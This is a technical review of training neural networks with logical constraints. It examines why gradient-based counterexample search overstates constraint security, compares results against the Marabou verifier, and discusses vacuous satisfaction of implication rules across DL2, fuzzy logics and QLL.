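The search can refute a property by finding a violation, but it cannot prove that the property holds. If it finds no violation, the property may hold throughout the region, or it may fail at an input the search never reached. A constraint security of 99% therefore means little unless the search was likely to find any violations that existed.

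### Training lowers a lower bound

Let z* be the input that the search returns for a training example. Since z* is one of the points in the region B, its loss can't exceed the largest loss in B:

L(φ)(z*) ≤ max over z ∈ B of L(φ)(z)

Training reduces the loss at the point the search finds, but the property holds throughout B only if the maximum loss over B is zero. The loss at the point found can fall to zero while the true maximum stays at 0.5 or rises. A guarantee requires a known upper bound on the maximum, which certified training computes. Flinkow and colleagues (2024) say in one passage that training on counterexamples minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, but in a later passage they correctly say that it minimises a lower bound.

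A weak search misses some violations during training, so the updates never correct them. If testing uses the same kind of search, it is likely to miss the same violations, so they don't lower the score.

### A violation that most searches miss

A function of one variable shows how a search can fail. Let

f(z) = 0.2 + |z| − 15 · max(0, 0.1 − |z − 0.8|)

and require f(z) ≥ 0 for every z between −1 and 1.

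| z | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The graph is a wide V with its lowest point at 0, plus a narrow dip between 0.7 and 0.9. The property fails only near the bottom of the dip, from about 0.764 to 0.831, which is 3.3% of the interval.

A search that minimises L(¬φ) decreases f. Starting from the point 0.1, small steps lead to a local minimum at 0, where f is 0.2. The search stops there without finding a violation, so L(φ) is 0 at the returned point, although the worst loss in the interval is 0.5. Extra steps from the same start don't change this result.

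A different start might find the violation. Small steps lead into the dip from any point to the right of 0.7, a region that covers 15% of the interval. Ten independent random starts therefore all miss the violation with probability 0.85^10, or about 0.20, and thirty all miss it with probability of about 0.008.

A search that maximises L(φ) does much worse, because L(φ) has a nonzero gradient only in the violating 3.3%. Ten random starts all miss the violation with probability 0.71, and thirty with probability 0.36.

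Steps that are too large can also jump over the bottom of the dip, and small steps may never reach it if there are too few of them. Auto-PGD's adaptive steps help, but the search could still settle at 0 if it starts nearby.

We can calculate the 15% in this example because we know the function. For a real network, we don't know what share of starts lead to a violation, and failed searches limit it only loosely. If n independent random starts all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all starts lead to a violation. That is about 10% for 30 restarts and 4% for 70. Even 70 failed restarts don't rule out a violation that one start in a thousand would reach.

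Violations this rare are easy to imagine in an image. If a search could reach one only when ten particular pixels each started in the right 15% of their range, the chance of reaching it from any one start would be 0.15^10, or about 6 in a billion.

### Gradient masking

Sometimes the gradient is useless almost everywhere, even though violations are common. Suppose the network in the example rounds z to the nearest hundredth before computing f. The property still fails around 0.8, but the output is now a step function, so its slope is zero except at the jumps and the search stays where it starts. The chance that one random start finds a violation falls from 15% to 3.5%.

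Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The network looks more robust because the search no longer has a useful gradient to follow, but the violations remain. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial examples and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. In the rounding example, one of their techniques would keep the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. This would restore the slope of f and bring the chance per start back to about 15%.

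Large gaps between a network's raw scores can mask its gradients, even without an explicit rounding step. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by 200, the other classes have probabilities of at most e^−200. 32-bit arithmetic stores these as zero, and the gradients of the probabilities vanish too. Multiplying all ten scores by a large constant can create such gaps without changing any prediction, so any image that could fool the network before still can.

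The loss can cause the same problem even when the network's own gradients are fine. This happens with DL2's L(φ) when a search maximises it starting from an input where the property holds.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a gradient search is failing, including that random sampling finds violations the search misses and that a larger radius doesn't lead to more violations. For some properties, a large radius also gives a test with a known answer. One such property is that the correct digit must score highest. At radius 0.5, the cube around every MNIST image contains the same uniformly grey image, and only one class can score highest there. The property can therefore hold for images of at most one class, or about 11% of the test set. If measured constraint security is well above 11% at this radius, the search is failing.

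### Networks that learn to defeat the search

Training can make a search worse at finding counterexamples over time, because the updates change the weights to lower the loss at the points the search returns. That loss can fall because the violations are gone or because the network has changed so that the search no longer finds them.

The clearest cases come from training with very short searches. In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step training because it takes much less computation than PGD, and added a random start. They found that the network's accuracy under PGD sometimes falls suddenly to nearly zero, even though the network still does well against the single-step search. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it also destroys robustness near the training images.

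A single step can miss a violation, as it does with the function f. A downhill step of length 1 from 0.1 lands at −0.9, where f is 1.1. Training checks the network there, finds nothing to correct, and never checks 0.8. In an image, a full-length step from the centre of the cube always ends at a corner, so the points in between also go unchecked. In 2020, Kim, Lee and Lee described networks that had collapsed in this way, classifying an image correctly after the full step but misclassifying it after a shorter step in the same direction.

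Andriushchenko and Flammarion, also in 2020, argued that a random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. They traced the collapse to loss that curves sharply inside the ball, which makes the gradient at one point a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away. They proposed a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points similar.

DL2's searches take between 7 and 50 steps in its published image experiments. This should make such a collapse much less likely, since the gradients would have to be misleading along a whole path instead of at one step. But training can still lower the loss by making the search fail, so testing the network with a different search from the one used in training is safer. Flinkow and colleagues doubled the number of steps for their 2024 tests, which helps if the search stops too early but not if the loss is flat.

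### What a verifier found after the search had failed

The best way to judge a search that finds no counterexample is to run a verifier on the same regions. Flinkow and colleagues did this in 2024 with Marabou, which, given enough time, either proves that a property holds throughout a region or finds a violation.

Verification becomes very slow for large networks, so they trained a small one, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 filters followed by layers of 16 and 10 units. They also had to change the property, because standard robustness compares two runs of the network, which their tools didn't support, and Marabou couldn't handle the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Instead, they required the raw score of the correct class to be at least 3 throughout a cube of radius 0.4.

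After training, the search found no violations in the DL2 network or the fuzzy-logic network, giving both a constraint security of 100%, compared with 79.68% for a network with ordinary training. Prediction accuracy was 93.07% for the DL2 network, 94.87% for the fuzzy-logic network and 96.50% for the ordinary network.

Marabou then checked 500 randomly chosen test images at five radii, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The run took almost 19 hours. The table shows for how many images it proved the property, found a violation, or ran out of time.

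| Radius | Ordinary: proved / violated / undecided | DL2: proved / violated / undecided | Fuzzy logic: proved / violated / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 / 196 / 109 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.35 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 117 / 228 / 155 | 84 / 225 / 191 |
| 0.4 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

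At the training radius of 0.4, Marabou found violations near 283 of the 500 images for the DL2 network. The search had found none.

Flinkow and colleagues report verified satisfaction as a share of the images that Marabou decided, which gives 73 of 356 (20.51%) for DL2 and 27 of 293 (9.22%) for fuzzy logic. Marabou left the rest of the 500 images undecided, so the share of all 500 that satisfies the property is between 14.6% and 43.4% for DL2 and between 5.4% and 46.8% for fuzzy logic. These ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two networks satisfies the property more often at this radius.

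Training on counterexamples did improve the networks. At radius 0.2, Marabou proved the property for 384 images with DL2 training and only 3 with ordinary training. Even if the property held in every undecided case for the ordinary network, its total would be only 59. An engineer who needs a property at radius 0.2 might therefore do well to train at 0.4 and verify at 0.2.

For the ordinary network, the search found no counterexample near about four fifths of the test images, but Marabou found one near each of the 500 images it checked at the same radius. Flinkow and colleagues attribute the network's high constraint security to the weakness of the property, which a network can satisfy by giving every class a high score. But if the network did satisfy the property near 80% of the images, Marabou would not have found violations near all 500. The search was more likely too weak to find the violations.

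The two trained networks also satisfied the property at 100% of randomly drawn neighbours. The search the paper describes starts from such points and maximises the constraint loss, so it can't move. The 100% constraint security therefore adds almost no information beyond the 100% constraint accuracy.

### Did the search and the verifier look at the same inputs?

The comparison is fair only if both programs examined the same region. Flinkow and colleagues give a radius of 0.4 for both, but they specified the property twice, once in the specification language Vehicle for Marabou and once in separate code for the training loss.

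The paper doesn't say whether the search or the verifier also kept pixels between 0 and 1. This matters for MNIST, where most pixels are black. A black pixel can range from 0 to 0.4 with the limit and from −0.4 to 0.4 without it. If Marabou ran without the limit, some of the violations it found might be impossible images that the search had rightly excluded. An example Vehicle robustness specification in the paper by Cordeiro and colleagues includes the limit, but this experiment may have used a different specification.

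Scaling could cause a larger mismatch. Many programs subtract 0.1307 from each MNIST pixel and then divide by 0.3081. A radius of 0.4 after this scaling is only about 0.12 on the original scale.

It would be simple to check both possibilities by testing whether each violation that Marabou found lies in the search region and running the trained network on it. Running the network would also catch errors caused by rounding. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a verifier that calculates with exact real numbers can return violations that don't occur in the network itself, which uses floating-point numbers of limited precision. Proofs of safety can be wrong for the same reason. Jia and Rinard devised an algorithm that searches for floating-point violations in regions that a verifier has certified as safe. A violation found by PGD is less prone to this problem because the search runs the floating-point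 network, though a very narrow violation might still disappear on different hardware.

A mismatch between the regions could explain some of the 283 violations. Later experiments make it less likely to be the main explanation, because in most of them a better loss was enough for the search to find about as many violations as Marabou did.

### Does a better loss close the gap?

In their 2026 work on Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), Flinkow and colleagues also used Marabou to check a random subset of the test images, again with a limit of 30 seconds. Its results can be compared with their two attacks, one using the loss from the logic used to train the network and the other using the loss from QLL. Verification took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for all the training. The searches during training were short, with 20 or 30 steps and only 2 or 3 restarts.

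The table gives the percentage of test images near which each method found a violation, and the percentage for which Marabou proved the property, both averaged over five training runs. The four properties are as follows:

- **Threshold:** the raw score of the correct digit must be at least 0.7.
- **Clothing and footwear:** a piece of clothing must score higher as its own class than as any kind of shoe, and the reverse for shoes.
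- **Highest score:** the correct digit must score highest.
- **Dice:** in a photograph of a die, the network must report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces.

| Property and radius | Trained with | Violations: own loss | Violations: QLL loss | Violations: Marabou | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 0.1 | DL2 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 46.6 | 24.2 |
| Threshold, 0.1 | QLL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 |
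| Clothing and footwear, 0.1 | DL2 | 0.2 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 31.0 |
| Clothing and footwear, 0.1 | QLL | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 87.2 |
| Highest score, 0.2 | DL2 | 29.6 | 76.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| Highest score, 0.2 | QLL | 32.3 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 46.0 |
| Dice, 4/255 | DL2 | 10.0 | 65.9 | 90.3 | 3.2 |
| Dice, 4/255 | QLL | 48.5 | 50.3 | 79.4 | 14.7 |

In the first three pairs of rows, the search with QLL's loss finds roughly as many violations as Marabou. In several rows it finds more, presumably because it finds violations for some images on which Marabou runs out of time. A gradient search with a better loss can therefore find most of the violations that DL2's own search misses.

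With fuzzy logics, the search can miss violations that exist near most images. For networks trained with Gödel logic on the highest-score property, the search found no violation for 94.7% of images, the figure reported as constraint security. Random sampling was almost as good at finding violations, since the networks satisfied the property at 95.3% of random neighbours. The verifier Marabou found violations near 99.6% of the images it checked and proved the property for none of them.

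The training search probably found too few violations for the updates to change these networks much. They behave almost exactly like networks with ordinary training, which satisfied the rule at 94.0% of random neighbours and for which Marabou also proved nothing, so they don't seem to have learned to hide their violations. A second dice experiment, with the weaker rule that the network must never report two opposite faces at once, supports this explanation. Its accuracy and verification figures for Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic match those for ordinary training to the last printed digit, which suggests that training on the property left these networks unchanged.

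Marabou's proofs give a lower limit on the true share of images that satisfy a property, and the share for which the search finds no counterexample gives an upper limit. On the highest-score property, the true share is between 46.0% and 67.8% for QLL, between 10.4% and 23.1% for DL2, and at most 0.3% for Gödel logic. These limits are approximate, because the search covered the whole test set and Marabou only a sample. For QLL, the limits are 22 percentage points apart, and the images that Marabou left undecided could account for the whole gap.

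The verified share varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. DL2 averages only 10.4%, so its spread is about what we would see if one of the five runs reached roughly 50% and the others stayed near zero. The difference between the two averages is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that QLL does better on this property. The results on the other properties also favor QLL. However, QLL is slightly less accurate, averaging 96.1% compared with 97.1% for DL2.

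On the dice property, the search misses many violations even with a better loss. For the networks trained with QLL, it found violations near 50.3% of the images, while Marabou found them near 79.4%. The search therefore missed violations near at least 29% of the images, or about 20 of the 68 in the test set. The property's formula joins six "or" statements with "and", so its loss may have more places where a search can get stuck, although the experiments don't establish the cause.

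Models trained with QLL satisfy every property at substantially higher verified rates than models trained with DL2 or the fuzzy logics. Flinkow and colleagues claim the same advantage over every competing logic, but that is overstated for the signal temporal logic (STL) loss, which gives the same results as QLL on the threshold property. On the rule against reporting opposite faces, the best version of QLL reached 82.9% verified satisfaction and the best version of STL 82.4%, well within the variation between runs. Much of the improvement on these properties may therefore come from a slope on both sides of the threshold, which both losses have. DL2's 2019 search also had one, but the 2026 comparison doesn't test it.

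Capucci and colleagues read the 2026 results as evidence that a low loss does not reliably lead to good verification results under any of the most popular differentiable logics. QLL does better in practice, but Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem connecting the loss measured in testing to whether the original property holds. They would like one because evaluating a loss takes far less computation than verification. But a theorem about the formula alone would not show what happens at inputs the search never visited.

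## Can a network satisfy the property without learning what was meant?

A verifier can prove that a network satisfies a formula, but the formula may allow behaviour that its writer never intended. Rules of the form "if A then B" are especially prone to this because they are true whenever A is false. For example, a network can satisfy "if the image looks like a cat, dog must score at least as high as frog" by never giving "cat" a high score. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Machine learning papers also call it "shortcut satisfaction" or, following He and colleagues, "implication bias".

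### How a false premise lowers the loss

DL2 reads "if A then B" as "not A, or B" and multiplies the losses of the two parts:

L(A ⟹ B) = L(¬A) · L(B)

Training can bring this product to zero by lowering either factor. Take the rule "if cat ≥ 0.1, then dog ≥ frog", and suppose that the network outputs cat 0.6, dog 0.1 and frog 0.3 at some input. Leaving out the small constant for strict inequalities, the loss is

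max(cat − 0.1, 0) · max(frog − dog, 0) = 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1

Its slope is 0.2 with respect to cat, −0.5 with respect to dog and 0.5 with respect to frog. A step against this gradient raises dog and lowers frog, as intended, but it also lowers cat, even if the image shows a cat.

In a real classifier the probabilities can't move independently. The network computes them from raw scores with the softmax function, which makes them add up to 1. When we take this into account, the slope of the loss with respect to cat's raw score is

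cat · (frog − dog) · (1.1 − 2 · cat)

This slope is slightly negative when cat is 0.6, so a gradient step on the raw scores would raise cat's score a little. When cat is between 0.1 and 0.55, the slope is positive and the step lowers the score. In this example, training therefore moves the network away from "cat" only when the network is fairly unsure.

Once cat falls below 0.1, the loss is zero and no longer corrects the order of dog and frog, however wrong it is. If cat stays below 0.1 throughout the region, no counterexample exists there, and a verifier could prove the property. A network can therefore have high constraint security, and even be verified, while satisfying the property only vacuously. Any logic whose loss is zero exactly when the formula holds has the same weakness, because the formula is true in these cases.

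### Which inferences DL2 supports

Given the implication A → B, modus ponens concludes B from A, and modus tollens concludes ¬A from ¬B. DL2's loss for the implication, the product L(¬A)·L(B), provides a gradient for both inferences. Its slope with respect to L(B) is L(¬A), which is positive when A holds, so training pushes the network towards making B true. Its slope with respect to L(¬A) is L(B), which is positive when B fails, so training also pushes the network towards making A false.

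Flinkow and colleagues conclude instead that DL2 cannot do modus tollens and can do modus ponens only in a limited range. They base this on the formula y(1 − x), where x and y are the DL2 values of A and B. But 1 − x is fuzzy logic's negation. In DL2, x is a loss with no upper limit, so 1 − x can be negative and isn't the loss of "not A". They describe DL2's negation correctly elsewhere in the paper.

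The results suggest that the experiments used the correct rule. With y(1 − x), a photograph of a frog would incur a large loss if the network scored it higher as a frog than as a dog, even with a cat probability of zero. Training on that loss should have reduced accuracy on frogs and several other classes, but DL2 slightly improved overall accuracy in the experiment with this rule. The mistake therefore probably affects only the theoretical comparison.

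### Even and odd digits

Flinkow and colleagues tested implications on MNIST with a two-part rule that applies within an L∞ radius of 0.4 around each image. Under the first part, if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the correct one must together have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The second part swaps "even" and "odd".

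About half of digits are even, so each of the rule's two parts should be vacuously true about half the time. In the table, Kleene-Dienes is Gödel logic with a different implication operator, and Reichenbach and Goguen are two versions of product logic.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security | Even half vacuous | Odd half vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.43% | 25.18% | 62.75% | 55.54% |
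| DL2 | 91.50% | 72.39% | 16.97% | 90.52% |
| Gödel | 91.66% | 89.47% | 94.45% | 94.96% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 90.41% | 77.59% | 52.34% | 55.10% |
| Goguen | 91.00% | 48.27% | 70.45% | 59.58% |
| Łukasiewicz | 90.83% | 99.93% | 0% | 100% |
| Reichenbach | 91.10% | 99.94% | 0% | 100% |
| Yager | 90.70% | 99.57% | 0% | 100% |

The three logics with more than 99% constraint security all satisfy the odd half vacuously every time. So does a "sigmoidal" variant of Reichenbach, designed to have better gradients, which reached 99.72%. Since the even half is never vacuous for these networks, the even digits must total at least 0.6 for every image, including images of odd digits. (The paper's text describes the reverse, which doesn't fit its percentages.)

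Such a network can still classify digits correctly. For an image of a seven, it could give 7 a probability of 0.25 and each of the five even digits 0.15. It would predict 7, which has the highest probability, and it would also satisfy the rule. The even half of the rule holds because the even digits total 0.75, exactly three times the odd total. The odd half doesn't apply because the odd total is below 0.6.

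DL2 often ends up in the same state. Its even total reaches 0.6 in 83% of cases, so at least a third of all cases must be odd digits with a high even total. The Gödel network satisfies both halves vacuously at least 89% of the time because it splits its probability almost equally between even and odd. Only Kleene-Dienes combines a large gain in constraint security with vacuity rates near one half. Flinkow and colleagues mark Reichenbach as the best result in this experiment, but that network always satisfies one half of the rule vacuously.

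### Cats, dogs and frogs

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Flinkow and colleagues used a rule like the one about cats for each of the ten classes, with a radius of 24/255. Each premise refers to a single class, so making the premise false can make the prediction wrong.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.83% | 64.96% | 36.96% |
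| DL2 | 65.54% | 78.23% | 61.69% |
| Gödel | 58.94% | 65.08% | 86.08% |
| Goguen | 52.50% | 97.65% | 79.65% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66% | 99.97% | 97.07% |
| Reichenbach | 13.06% | 99.93% | 13.25% |

Training with Łukasiewicz logic gives the highest constraint security, but accuracy is not far above the 10% that guessing would achieve. Flinkow and colleagues explain that the network learns to give "cat" a low probability even when the image shows a cat. In the extreme case, a network could answer "ship" with near certainty for every photograph and still satisfy all ten rules, as long as it scored "airplane" at least as high as "deer", as the rule for ships requires.

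Reichenbach, Kleene-Dienes, Yager and the sigmoidal variant did even worse. Their accuracy fell to between 13% and 17%, and their constraint security was lower than with ordinary training.

The Gödel result has a different problem, which is that the search found fewer violations than random sampling did. The property held at 86.08% of the points the search returned but at only 65.08% of random points. At most about 65% of the images can therefore satisfy the property throughout their neighbourhoods, despite the higher constraint security.

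DL2 was the only logic that didn't reduce accuracy, and it is unclear why. Direct pressure to make the premise false can't explain the difference, because there is less of it with the fuzzy logics. In those logics, "cat ≥ 0.1" is fully true for any value above 0.1, so the premise has zero gradient there.

### Premises the network cannot change

Fischer and colleagues had avoided this problem in their original class-similarity property by using the dataset label, which training can't change, as the premise of each rule. In the rule about cars, for example, if the image is labelled "car", L(¬A) is the constant ξ, which they set to 1, so the loss equals the loss of the conclusion. For any other image, the loss is zero.

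Flinkow and colleagues replaced the label with the network's own output so they could compare how the logics treat a premise that is only partly true. The change also gave the network a way to make the premise false.

Premises about the input are equally safe. In the ACAS Xu rules, a network can't change the distance to the intruding aircraft, and the search never leaves the region that the premise describes. A designer can therefore prevent this kind of vacuous satisfaction by stating the premise in terms of labels or inputs, but this isn't possible for every rule. If a rule covers what a network should do when its prediction is uncertain, for example, its premise has to refer to the network's output.

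### Badly stated properties

Properties without an "if" can also have unintended solutions. For example, a network can meet the raw-score threshold in the verification experiment by Flinkow and colleagues by raising all ten scores together. Cross-entropy doesn't penalize this shift because it depends only on the probabilities, which don't change.

They suggest also requiring every other score to stay below the threshold. A uniform shift can't satisfy this requirement, and the stronger property implies that the prediction is correct. But a verifier would need ten queries per image instead of one.

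Even "robustness" can mean several things. Casadio and colleagues distinguish four definitions, each of which must hold for every z in a ball of radius ε around x:

| Kind of robustness | Condition |
|---|---|
| Classification | the correct class c has the highest output at z |
| Approximate classification | f(z)_c ≥ η |
| Standard | ‖f(z) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz | ‖f(z) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − x‖ |

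(Their printed formulas have the training label in place of f(x). Read literally, the Lipschitz condition would then require a perfect output at x itself, so the table uses f(x).)

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no point of the ball is further than ε from x. The reverse is not true, since an output can jump by a small amount between two almost identical inputs. Approximate classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 0.5. With η = 0.4, a network could satisfy the approximate property by giving the correct class a probability of 0.42 while giving a wrong class 0.5.

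Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Suppose standard robustness allows each probability to move by at most δ = 0.1, and the network gives an image of a seven a 51% probability of being a seven. A small change to the image that lowers this to 49% can turn the prediction into a nine, although no probability has moved by more than δ. If the probability instead falls from 85% to 55%, the prediction is unchanged, but standard robustness fails.

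Only the two classification definitions rule out a network that gives every image the same output, because they refer to the correct class. But both can be too strict near ambiguous images. Casadio and colleagues point out that a small change to such an image should sometimes change its class, and that enforcing classification robustness on a dataset with many of these images can greatly reduce accuracy. They consider classification robustness the easiest definition to interpret, but Lipschitz robustness more desirable over the whole input space.

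They also argue that classification robustness can't be written directly as a constraint loss, because "the class with the highest output" is not a differentiable function. This claim is too strong, since DL2's query language instead compares the chosen class's output with each of the others, and the later highest-score experiments trained networks on those comparisons.

### Teaching a network to recognise sixes

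Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, designed a test in which vacuous satisfaction is easy to see. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the MNIST training set and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a nine after a half turn, the original is a six.

The network trained with DL2 satisfied the rule for 91.3% of the sixes, always because it didn't classify the rotated image as a nine. It recognised none of the sixes. The network with ordinary training had classified about 73% of the rotated sixes as nines, so it already had most of the information the rule needs.

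The softmax function is probably the reason. Let p₉ be the probability of a nine for the rotated image and p₆ the probability of a six for the original. If the rule is written as "p₉ = 0 or p₆ = 1", DL2's loss is p₉ · (1 − p₆). The labelled data contain no sixes, so p₆ starts near zero. With p₉ = 0.8 and p₆ = 0.001, the slope of the loss is 0.16 for the rotated image's raw score for nine and −0.0008 for the original's raw score for six. A gradient step on the raw scores therefore lowers the score for nine 200 times as much as it raises the score for six.

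Li and colleagues replace DL2's product with a weighted average:

τ · L(¬A) + (1 − τ) · L(B)

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, changes during training and is meant to capture which part of the rule should hold for a given input. For "or", training moves the weight towards the part with the smaller loss, and for "and", towards the part with the larger loss. The method also automatically balances the constraint against prediction accuracy.

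Once the weights in the weighted average have settled, a statement that is easier to satisfy never has a larger loss than a stricter one. DL2 doesn't guarantee this. If A has a loss of 0.5 and B has a loss of 3, DL2 gives "A or B" a loss of 1.5, which is more than the loss of A alone. The weighted average settles at 0.5.

With this method, the network recognised 97.7% of the sixes, but the theory doesn't explain this success. The weights for "or" settle on whichever part has the smaller loss, so a false premise still gives a loss of zero.

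Takemura and Inoue (2026) ran a similar test in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* and got a very different result for the same method. The table combines the two studies.

| Method | Tested by | Accuracy on all digits | Rotated sixes not classified as nines | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Li and colleagues | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
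| DL2 | Li and colleagues | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights | Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 49.7% | 97.7% |
| Learned weights | Takemura and Inoue | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| Matrix method | Takemura and Inoue | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | Takemura and Inoue | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |

Takemura and Inoue trained for only five epochs on 10,000 examples, which may be part of the reason. Still, the learned weights don't prevent the shortcut in every setup.

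Takemura and Inoue's own method stores the rules in a matrix, with a separate entry for each basic statement, such as "the rotated image is a nine". It penalises the network when it can derive a violation. They attribute its success to this direct link between outputs and statements, which they say forces the outputs to be nearly binary. But a network that always gives "nine" a probability of exactly 0 also has a binary output, and it satisfies the rule vacuously. NeurASP, another system in their comparison, has the same kind of link but recognised no sixes. DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars, lacks the link but did slightly better than the matrix method. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that the link alone is not enough and that how the system optimises the rule also matters.

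The matrix method was also less reliable in other conditions. When they removed the labels from the nines instead and reversed the rule, it recognised 65.6% of the nines, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised 42.4% of the sixes and 19.4% of the nines.

Both studies apply the rule to images from the dataset and their rotations, without searching for counterexamples, so they don't show how well these remedies would work in DL2's training loop. However, Li and colleagues found that their method satisfied the constraints more often than DL2 on three other tasks. In one, the network read handwritten formulas under the rule that two operators can't be next to each other. With labels for 2% of the training data, their method reached 82.4% satisfaction and 65.1% accuracy, compared with 57.5% and 62.9% for DL2.

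### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A network can also satisfy a rule without making any premise false. Takemura and Inoue trained networks to recognise digits from sums alone, using only four combinations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that classifies 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The matrix method recognised only 41.1% of the digits from 0 to 4.

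Training may fail to find the intended meaning even when the rules determine it completely. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves the correct reading of the digits as the only consistent one, but it raised the accuracy of the matrix method to only 68.3%. Also adding 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 raised it to 99.5%.

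## What can give the guarantee that gradient search cannot?

A guarantee must cover every input in a region, including those that a search never tries. Engineers can get one by retraining a network until a verifier proves the property, by training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss, or by building the network so that its outputs always satisfy the property. In each case, the guarantee covers only the formula and region they specified.

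### Why proofs take so long

A verifier treats the network as a set of equations and looks for an input that solves them together with the negation of the property. If no solution exists, the property holds. The linear parts of a network are easy to handle. ReLU is the difficult part, because a = max(0, b) means

a ≥ 0, a ≥ b, and (a = 0 or a = b)

Each "or" splits the problem into two cases, so a network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of cases.

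Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, give a small example with two ReLUs:

N(x) = −max(0, 2x + 8) + 5 · max(0, −3x − 7) + 2

The property is that N(x) ≤ 0 for every x ≤ 0. If x is between −2 and 0, then 2x + 8 is always positive and −3x − 7 is always negative, so only one case is possible, with the first ReLU active and the second inactive. The network then reduces to −2x − 6, which lies between −6 and −2, so the property holds there. Below −2 both ReLUs can switch, so the verifier has to check the other cases. One of them contains a violation at x = −3, where N(x) = 10.

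Verifiers use bounds in this way to rule out cases, but they can't always rule out enough of them. The *Reluplex* paper proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but every known algorithm for finding one or ruling one out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Users therefore set a time limit and count an image as unproved when the time runs out. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and verifying the networks from one training method on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 hours. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours, and the comparison between training methods came out the same. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures show a reduction by a factor of about six.

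### Retraining until the verifier finds nothing

Flinkow and colleagues noted in 2024 that DL2's counterexamples could come from any suitable source, not only from PGD. A verifier would be one such source, but at up to 30 seconds per image, it could take 500 hours to go through the 60,000 MNIST training images once. It is more practical to finish training, run the verifier once, and train again if the proof fails. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method they first used to write programs automatically.

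Zavatteri and colleagues apply it to networks as follows:

1. Train a network from random weights on the dataset.
2. Ask the verifier for inputs that violate the property, and stop if there are none.
3. Keep each violating input, but replace the network's output with the nearest output that satisfies the formula.
4. Add these corrected examples to the dataset, along with randomly altered copies that satisfy the formula, and return to step 1.

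In the small example, the corrected pair is the input −3 with the output 0. If a rule requires mopping to get the lowest score, and the network gives mopping 0.5 and one other action 0.3, the nearest allowed output gives both 0.4. This method computes and stores a target for each counterexample, whereas DL2 only pushes the outputs in a better direction.

Zavatteri and colleagues tested the method on a household robot. The network takes 28 inputs, such as the distances to the nearest people, and scores eight actions by how appropriate they are. The dataset has 11,050 examples scored by human judges. Under one rule, mopping the floor must be the least appropriate action if the nearest child is within 0.6 metres. This rule has a single region for the whole domain, so one proof is enough to guarantee that the network obeys it.

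Zavatteri and colleagues tried five network shapes, with 54 to 100 hidden units, at three learning rates each. All 15 runs ended with a proof of the child rule after 16 to 65 rounds. The runs took between 14 minutes and 2.5 hours, and most of that time usually went into training. Verification took less than 40 seconds in total in each of 14 runs, but 5,772 seconds in the other, which used the largest network. The same network shape needed only 22 and 39 seconds at the other two learning rates, so network size predicts proof time poorly.

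Obtaining the proofs reduced accuracy only slightly. The mean squared error on test data was between 0.059 and 0.066 before the loop and between 0.061 and 0.067 after it.

A second rule was harder for some of the networks. If a person is within 0.6 metres, mopping must score no higher than it does in any situation where an animal is that close. One run took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its error rose from 0.06 to 0.161. The run added 118,480 examples to a training set of 8,840. The random copies may be part of the reason. According to the paper, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but all the real inputs and scores lie between 0 and 1, so most of the copies would be far from any real situation.

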